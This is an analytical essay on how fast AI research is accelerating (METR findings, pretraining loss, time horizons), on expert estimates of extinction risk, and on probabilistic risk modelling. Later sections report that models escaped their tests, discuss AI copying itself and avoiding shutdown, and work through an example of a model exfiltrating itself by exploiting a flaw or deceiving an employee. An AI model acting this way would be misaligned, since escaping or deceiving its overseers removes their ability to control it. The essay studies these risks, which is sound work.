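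Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The same numbers also give some reason to doubt that extrapolation. If doubling progress takes a tenfold gain in labour, and sustaining the doubled rate takes a still larger gain, the models have to keep improving quickly just to keep the feedback loop from weakening.

The doubling could also have a less dramatic explanation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's models sped up similarly in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025. Perhaps each company got the same one-off boost from reinforcement learning at different times, which would help to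 explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Epoch AI, which maintains the original index, also found that capabilities improved faster around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. METR's staff saw the redacted evidence and still attributed most of the speedup to AI. Their view should be taken seriously, but it doesn't substitute for the data.

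Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this situation, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is the plausible cause. The company said in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

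### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, as a shared measure of progress. He published OpenAI's own figures for models back to GPT-3.5, which measure how well each model predicts a fixed sample of the company's code that was not in the training data. The loss was 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment of code rose from 37% to 47%.

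*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the new pace, or about three years at the old one. Pachocki also thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

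AI may not have caused the break. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once in a model finished around March 2026. If so, the line should flatten once that backlog of research is used up. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used a small sample.

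The sevenfold figure does not measure the speed-up of AI as a whole. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the models became far more useful. Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own curve. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

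It also seems possible for a model's loss to show a break without a matching break in its measured capabilities. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

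A flatter curve would not be very reassuring either. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) think that further training may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes about half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a human expert. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recently it has doubled about every four months.

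The newest time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If time horizons double every four months, the ends of that interval are nearly 15 months of progress apart. The test set had few long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Mythos Preview then scored "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of what the tasks could measure.

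In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while judgement lags behind coding.

The time horizon would have to double seven times to grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours. Counting from the spring of 2026, it would reach that length in the second half of 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in 2030 if each takes seven. Ord objects to treating such a date as a forecast of superhuman AI, because nobody knows which horizon would be enough. AI has repeatedly mastered a benchmark only for people to find another ability that it lacks, and this could happen once more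 or ten more times.

### Where the loop could stall

Judgement is the bottleneck best supported by evidence. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Ord argues that AI research also involves spotting important conceptual problems and inventing new approaches, which current systems have not shown they can do. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Dwarkesh Patel answers, thinks most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can improve on without gaming it.

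Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that AI research has unusually good measures of progress, such as pretraining loss. Others could include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. A method developed to improve one measure often helps elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation. Anthropic adds that great new ideas come years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

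One of Anthropic's experiments supports both sides. The company asked Claude agents to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Patel's reply therefore works better for research that already has a good measure of success than for the work of finding one.

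Real-world data could also be scarce. Models have improved fastest where a program can check their answers, as in coding and mathematics. Ord says an AI that learned to run a café in the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Pretraining has also depended heavily on better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of yearly training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. However, Patel says that the data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic text, and AI could take over that work. This answers the objection well for pretraining, but not for skills like running a café.

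Ege Erdil doubts a rapid explosion mainly because compute for experiments is limited. He thinks there is too little evidence so far that better AI could keep getting much more out of a fixed pool of compute and data over many rounds. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for obstacles at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That finding is about the near future, while Erdil's doubt is mostly about whether the loop of AI improving AI can continue through a very large improvement.

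The last objection is that businesses are slow to adopt AI. One of Patel's readers uses it at work every day and sees nothing like an explosion. Patel agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything, but he thinks the loop only requires AI to be good at AI research. The loop could then produce in one year as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Ord compares even a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who lacks the experience to run a large company. If Patel is right about the loop, slow adoption would delay the economic effects but not superintelligence. The public would then have less warning, because AI could surpass its developers before most workplaces had changed much.

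### Forecasts

Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo compared their forecasts in the November 2026 discussion that Patel hosted. Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50% likely that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether better software alone can sustain the loop of AI improving AI. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will then disappear fairly quickly.

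In July, Ord gave a median estimate of 2038 for the arrival of AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science. His 80% interval runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. He thinks compute growth will slow because companies cannot keep raising their spending or diverting chips from other uses as they have so far. He also thinks AI may need the kind of new ideas that come rarely, and he gives weight to how much experts disagree.

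These forecasts are closer together than their median dates suggest. If Ord's interval leaves equal chances on either side, he gives about 10% to the next three years, half of Erdil's figure for a slightly shorter period and a somewhat different milestone. The gap matters when deciding whether to act now or wait for evidence. If the risk is spread evenly over the time to 2029, waiting one year carries about a 10% chance of being overtaken on Erdil's estimate and 28% on a 50% estimate. Erdil still thinks it is too early to pause, so people who disagree about halting now are not divided only by how short their forecasts are.

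### What 2027 should look like

The accelerating loop and the one-off boost both fit the data of 2026, but they imply different results for 2027.

| Measure | If the loop is accelerating | If 2026 was mostly a one-off boost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Keeps falling by 0.156 a year or more, and passes 0.70 by the middle of the year | Falls more slowly as the backlog of research runs out |
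| Anthropic's capability index | Rises three or more times as fast as before October 2025 | Rises about twice as fast, or slows down |
| Time horizons | Double in clearly less than four months | Double every four months or more |
| Judgement | METR's staff begin to use evaluations that models design | Coding improves while tests of judgement lag |
| Companies that have already sped up | Speed up a second time | Improve at a steady rate |

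Kokotajlo expects something close to the middle column, and Erdil's views fit the right-hand column better. Ord's range covers both. One slow year would hardly change a forecast that extends past 2100, but a model that came up with a fruitful new research direction by itself would remove one of his main reasons for expecting a long wait.

Impressive new abilities would be much weaker evidence than a change in pace. Erdil himself expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. People unaware of his forecast might take these abilities as proof that Kokotajlo was right. The rates in the table would be a better guide, but companies hold most of the data behind them, and Anthropic has already withheld much of what METR considered most informative.

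## Expert estimates, fear and other sources of error

How dangerous superintelligence would be is a separate question from when it might arrive. Most published estimates of the danger are opinions. A researcher or forecaster weighs the arguments and names a probability, which many people call "P(doom)". These estimates range from almost zero to near certainty, and people on each side tend to attribute the other side's estimates to fear, wishful thinking or financial interest.

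### What a stated probability means

When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rains on about one in ten of the days with that forecast, but nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way. A 10% estimate expresses how strongly one person believes extinction will happen, given what they know, and two careful people with the same evidence can give different figures. Even so, someone who says 10% should accept roughly ten times as large a sacrifice to remove the risk as someone who says 1%.

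Forecasts of human extinction are hard to check by waiting for the outcome. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare them, and if it survives, that is only weak evidence for the lower forecasts. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. They therefore give survival a 90% and a 99.9% chance, so survival is only 1.11 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first.

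An estimate is also hard to interpret without the event, deadline and assumptions behind it. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within that period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes the 46% in a list of estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It also warns that people use "doom" for several outcomes. But Christiano's figures differ by only a factor of about two across definitions, so definitions can explain little of a range that wide.

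Most surveys ask about harm from AI in general, whereas *P* is conditional on somebody deploying superintelligence. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 5% chance that it both arrives and ends humanity in that time, their *P* is about 10%.

### Surveys and tournaments

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest survey, which questions people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Each researcher who answered about extinction saw one of three versions of the question. The table compares their answers with those of two smaller groups.

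| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | None | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause the same | 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in a 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
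| Superforecasters in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

In the second row, the median estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The estimate was probably higher because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. If a change of wording can double the answer, the difference between 5% and 10% means little.

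The means differ even more. The mean answer to the first version was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The mean makes sense for someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, but the median is safer if some people write 50% when they have no idea.

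The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people predict, ran the tournament in the summer of 2022. It asked experts on various dangers and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, to try to persuade one another. After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed. The experts gave a 20% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 9%. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'.

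Survey results depend as much on who answers as on what is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a public event at Harvard a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the talks began. The median answer fell between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. People who choose to attend talks about extinction are unlikely to have typical views. The same is true of the AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit. They have thought about the subject more than most conference authors have, but many chose their careers because they were already worried.

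Researchers who know less about AI safety may err the other way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or it may be that only people who already worry learn them, and the survey can't show which explanation is right. It does suggest that many of the experts who give low figures have not considered the main argument.

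In a newer survey, more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). That is compatible with a median *P* of 5%, since a 5% chance of losing everything is high.

### The warnings of 2026

Several researchers gave much-quoted estimates of AI risk in the autumn of 2026. Reuters reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, estimated about 50%. In November, Christiano told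 Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

Hubinger and Christiano both gave 10%, but in answer to different questions. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years, which is about 1% a year if spread evenly, a tenth of Christiano's rate. But Christiano's event is milder. In the lecture that Wells (2026) transcribes in *Driverless*, Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and neither an ordinary person nor Donald Trump could stop them, any more than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition includes takeovers in which everybody lives.

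Irving's 50% estimate has no deadline. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) describes the next two to ten years as the period in which people's actions will settle the outcome, which is not a prediction that everyone will be dead by 2036. Irving also does not claim the figure is precise. It reflects several basic disputes about AI that he thinks will remain open until it is too late to change course, and he concludes that development should pause now.

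Newspapers sometimes merge these claims. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) appears to combine Hubinger's percentage with the date given by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, Hubinger's minimum of 10% would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

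Christiano is the only one of the four whose figures allow a rough estimate of *P*. He gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a 10% risk of takeover implies a *P* of about 30%. *P* should be higher for a launch at full speed, because he says racing ahead without precautions would carry "significantly more than" a 10% risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, puts Christiano's estimate of the chance of disaster at 50% if developers go as fast as they can.

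Constantin reports that Christiano changed his mind because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and METR had measured faster progress at Anthropic. Both are mainly evidence about how soon superintelligence might come. His near-term warning is therefore only as reliable as the forecast of a very fast transition. If AI progress is slow in 2027, the estimate of near-term risk should fall sharply, even if nobody learns anything new about control.

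### How fear distorts judgement

Around 1980, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic traced such differences mostly to dread and unfamiliarity. People dread dangers that are uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many at once, and they find dangers unfamiliar when they seem new, invisible and poorly understood.

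Superintelligence has nearly all of these features, so people would probably rate it as very risky even if it weren't. But Slovic did not think the public was simply wrong, because experts mostly judged risk by deaths per year, while other people also considered whether a technology could cause a catastrophe. Researchers could compare people's fear of nuclear power with accident records. No such records exist for superintelligence, so researchers cannot calculate how much of an estimate is due to dread.

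Vivid outcomes also make people less sensitive to probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" in a 2002 article, and an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee demonstrates it well. They asked people what they would pay to avoid losing $20, and people typically offered $1 when the chance of the loss was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, a more vivid outcome, people offered $7 at 1% and only $10 at 99%.

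Someone who pictures the death of their children may demand a halt whether *P* is 0.1% or 30%. That is a reason to be careful with polls in which people say that extinction is possible and then ask for action. The same insensitivity to probability can also make people do too little about a 30% risk if it feels much like a 1% risk.

### How people talk themselves into calm

People also neglect dangers they haven't experienced. In the United States, owners typically let a new flood insurance policy lapse after two to four years, usually because no flood has come. Human extinction is an extreme case, because nobody can remember one. However dangerous the past was, anyone alive today will find that humanity survived it, so the fact that no technology has ever killed everyone is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Smaller disasters and near misses are more informative, because people survive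 to record them.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a more personal reason for calm, admitting that he resisted thinking about the subject because it might impose duties he would rather avoid. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of death within five years, he could face his one-year-old grandson without making a big effort to lower it. He had once avoided a book on animal welfare for the same reason, and carried on eating meat. He also says that his old arguments against extinction risk were the kind that make people who know the subject roll their eyes.

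Many people say AI might destroy humanity but don't change their behavior. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. Using a chatbot is consistent with sincere fear of AI, because giving it up would not noticeably lower the risk.

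Companies that sell chips or AI services have a motive to play down the risks, because they lose money if customers or lawmakers become frightened. Governments that want AI for their armed forces have a similar motive. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected Coxon's warning.

### Whether companies gain from warnings

A company might also profit from saying that its product could end the world, because the warning makes the product sound powerful. David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, thinks the industry benefits from vagueness about what AI is. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (Karpf, 2026), he complains that "AI" now refers to spam filters, the best current models and systems that nobody has built. Impressive facts about the first two can then make stories about the third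 more believable.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried but argues that every part of Amodei's plan would help Anthropic. He says rivals would have to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic would, he argues, earn far less than the staff beside them and sooner or later apply for jobs there. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, and adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

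Coxon denied that the warnings were marketing. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public statements understate their staff's fears.

A company's business motive for warning about AI makes its warning weaker evidence of danger, but doesn't make the warning false. Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. Because warnings are good for business, the company would issue one 80% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate, but only to 13%. If the warning came instead from someone equally likely to give it when the danger was serious, but only 10% likely to give it otherwise, the estimate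 should rise to 47%.

The same holds for fear, because people who believe that AI may kill their families will usually be frightened whether or not they are right. Their fear doesn't help to decide whether training produces bad aims or whether a superintelligence could get round its overseers, and neither does a sceptic's ownership of Nvidia shares. Motives are more useful for deciding which remedies to distrust. Karpf's best points are about who would supervise the companies, and someone could accept all of them and still put *P* at 50%.

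### What forecasting records show

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI benchmark results that later occurred.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

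The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and in November it helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd, who expects faster AI progress than most, had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

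Other forecasts did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions in a survey with the results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best model reached 40.7%. Their predictions were too low by about 13 percentage points on simple computer tasks and by 20 on a cybersecurity test. Most forecasters, including Todd, also rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, expected AI to replace some workers much sooner than it did, and has admitted the mistake (Bolt, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*).

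We can learn a good deal about timing from these records. The superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress, so anyone who relies on them for a date should move it earlier. The records are much less informative about *P*, because predicting a test score is a different skill from predicting whether a superintelligence would obey, and no one has a track record on the second kind of prediction.

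An error about timing affects *P* indirectly, because a shorter wait leaves less time for safety work. Suppose the superforecasters' *P* was 0.38% and they expected superintelligence 20 years too late. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, losing those 20 years multiplies *P* by about eight, to 3%. That would match the 2022 AI experts' estimate but still be far below Irving's. Hinton's error shows that an expert can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about how quickly the world changes as a result, and *P* depends on both.

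### Sceptics and worriers try to agree

In April and May 2023, the same institute tried to find out why the two camps disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024. The project recruited 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. It found the worried participants, all experts, through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Participants read each other's arguments, debated them and searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds.

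At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. A later journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), presents the project as a study of the limits of such collaborations.

Sceptics and worried participants both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100, but they differed over what would happen next. Sceptics expected change to be slow and people to respond to problems, and they wanted strong evidence before believing in something without precedent. Worried participants thought precedent was a poor guide because AI would be a new kind of agent. The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the stalemate arose because participants hadn't engaged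 or hadn't understood each other.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and included large falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The worried group then gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics mostly doubted that AI would destroy humanity this century, but they were not confident that it would turn out well. Their view allows for slow harms such as gradual disempowerment.

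The remaining gap is large enough to change the decision about a halt. In the timing model described earlier, with safety progress of 10% a year and realistic death rates, waiting is worthwhile only if *P* is above about 8% for people who count only existing lives, or just under 1% on the impersonal view. The sceptics' figure of 0.12% is below both limits, and the worried group's 20% is above both. Averaging the two figures doesn't settle the question, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary mean is 10%, which is above both limits, while the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7%, which is above only the lower one.

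One of the best short-term questions for resolving the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants' answers implied that settling this question would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between their risk estimates.

A made-up example helps explain why it was so little. Suppose a worried participant thinks the finding is 50% likely, and would raise their risk estimate from 20% to 25% if it were made and lower it to 15% if it weren't. A sceptic thinks it is 10% likely, and would go from 0.12% to 1% if it were made. The finding would multiply the sceptic's estimate by about eight, yet widen the gap between the two from about 20 percentage points to 24. The gap would narrow only if evaluators repeatedly failed to find capable models dangerous.

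By December 2026, events had moved a long way toward that crux but had not clearly settled it. Models at OpenAI and other companies had escaped their tests, although Reuters noted in September that AI had caused no major intentional harm to people. Escaping a test is easier than surviving attempts at shutdown, and whether a model meets the crux depends heavily on the exact wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results pointed out that one criterion seemed to require copies that restart each other when one is deactivated, and another an AI that can break into secure private computing clusters and run there. The second would be far harder for a frontier model, which needs specialised hardware, so a careful evaluator could conclude that a model met only the first.

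No one can say when the deeper disagreements, about how societies respond to powerful AI and how much to trust precedent, will be settled. After the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, people can no longer assume they will have decades to watch AI develop. That progress did less to weaken the sceptics' main argument, because they had already expected very capable AI within the century and still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

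## Building a risk estimate from how systems work

Expert estimates of *P* range from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Another approach is to work out the risk from what people know about the system that might cause it. Physicists have done this for two ways people feared the world could be destroyed, and showed that the danger from each was negligible.

### Two disasters that physicists could bound

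The scientists who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere had a specific process in mind. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy. That energy might heat the neighbouring air until its nuclei fused too, and so on around the planet. Three Manhattan Project physicists, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, wrote up the calculations in 1946.

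Such a reaction spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes easily because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists assumed the worst case, in which two nuclei react whenever they touch. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, which only bombs far larger than any then planned could have produced. The physicists still thought further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complicated and rested on few experiments.

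The second fear concerned the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together near Geneva. Critics worried that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. But cosmic rays have been striking the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than the LHC's collisions. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) estimates that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth, and concludes from this and other evidence that the collider is safe.

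This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, quotes the physicists Giddings and Mangano conceding that the Earth might not trap such black holes in every scenario. They filled the gap by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole and have survived far longer than they could have if such black holes were dangerous. For strangelets, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a safety review for an earlier American collider, relies partly on the survival of the Moon, whose bare surface has also been hit by cosmic rays for billions of years.

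### Why nobody can do this for AI yet

Both calculations used well-tested theory. Energy is conserved in a nuclear explosion just as it is in a laboratory. No comparable theory connects how developers train a model to the aims it ends up with.

The physicists could also make a worst-case assumption and still get a reassuring answer, because nuclei can't react more often than they collide. In the worst case, a superintelligence would aim to take over, and nobody knows of a limit on its abilities that would make this safe. There is also no natural experiment to draw on, because nobody has observed a superintelligence.

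Nitrogen also doesn't adapt to people's precautions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes this point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it.

The nearest equivalent to a physical bound is an argument from inability. A model that can't navigate a computer network can't take over a data centre, whatever its goals. This argument is a good reason to be calm about weak models, but it can't apply to a system defined as superhuman.

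*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the space shuttle *Challenger* to answer some people's conclusion that nobody should put numbers on AI risk. Engineers had warned against launching the shuttle, which broke apart in 1986, and they had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also an option.

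### From a feared event to a number

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long used probabilistic risk assessment for accidents that are too rare to estimate from past cases. The method calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of the smaller failures that would lead to it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, adapt the method to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

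The analyst first defines the harm precisely enough that people could agree on whether it had happened. "AI gets out of hand" is too vague, but "a model runs outside its developer's control for a month" is precise enough. The analyst then maps a path to that harm, using an event tree or a fault tree. An event tree starts from a first event and branches forward through what might follow. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. With either method, the analyst splits the path into steps small enough to measure or to ask an expert about.

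Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model tries to copy itself to an outside computer. It could get out through a software flaw (20%) or by tricking an employee (10%). Either route is enough, so its chance of getting out is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. The copy then has a 50% chance of surviving for a month. The harm requires all three steps, so its probability is

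0.10 × 0.28 × 0.50 = 1.4%.

In a real assessment, each of these numbers would be a distribution, meaning a range of values with some more likely than others. Analysts use measurements where they can. Otherwise they ask experts, who typically estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. A computer picks a value for each step from its distribution, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of totals.

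The analyst can then find which step's uncertainty affects the total most. If the chance that the model tries to escape is between 1% and 50%, the total ranges from 0.14% to 7%. If the chance of surviving a month is between 40% and 60%, the total ranges only from 1.1% to 1.7%. Research money should therefore go to estimating how likely the model is to try to escape. The analyst can also use the tree to compare precautions. Fixing the software flaw would still leave a risk of 0.5%, because the model could try to escape through the employee.

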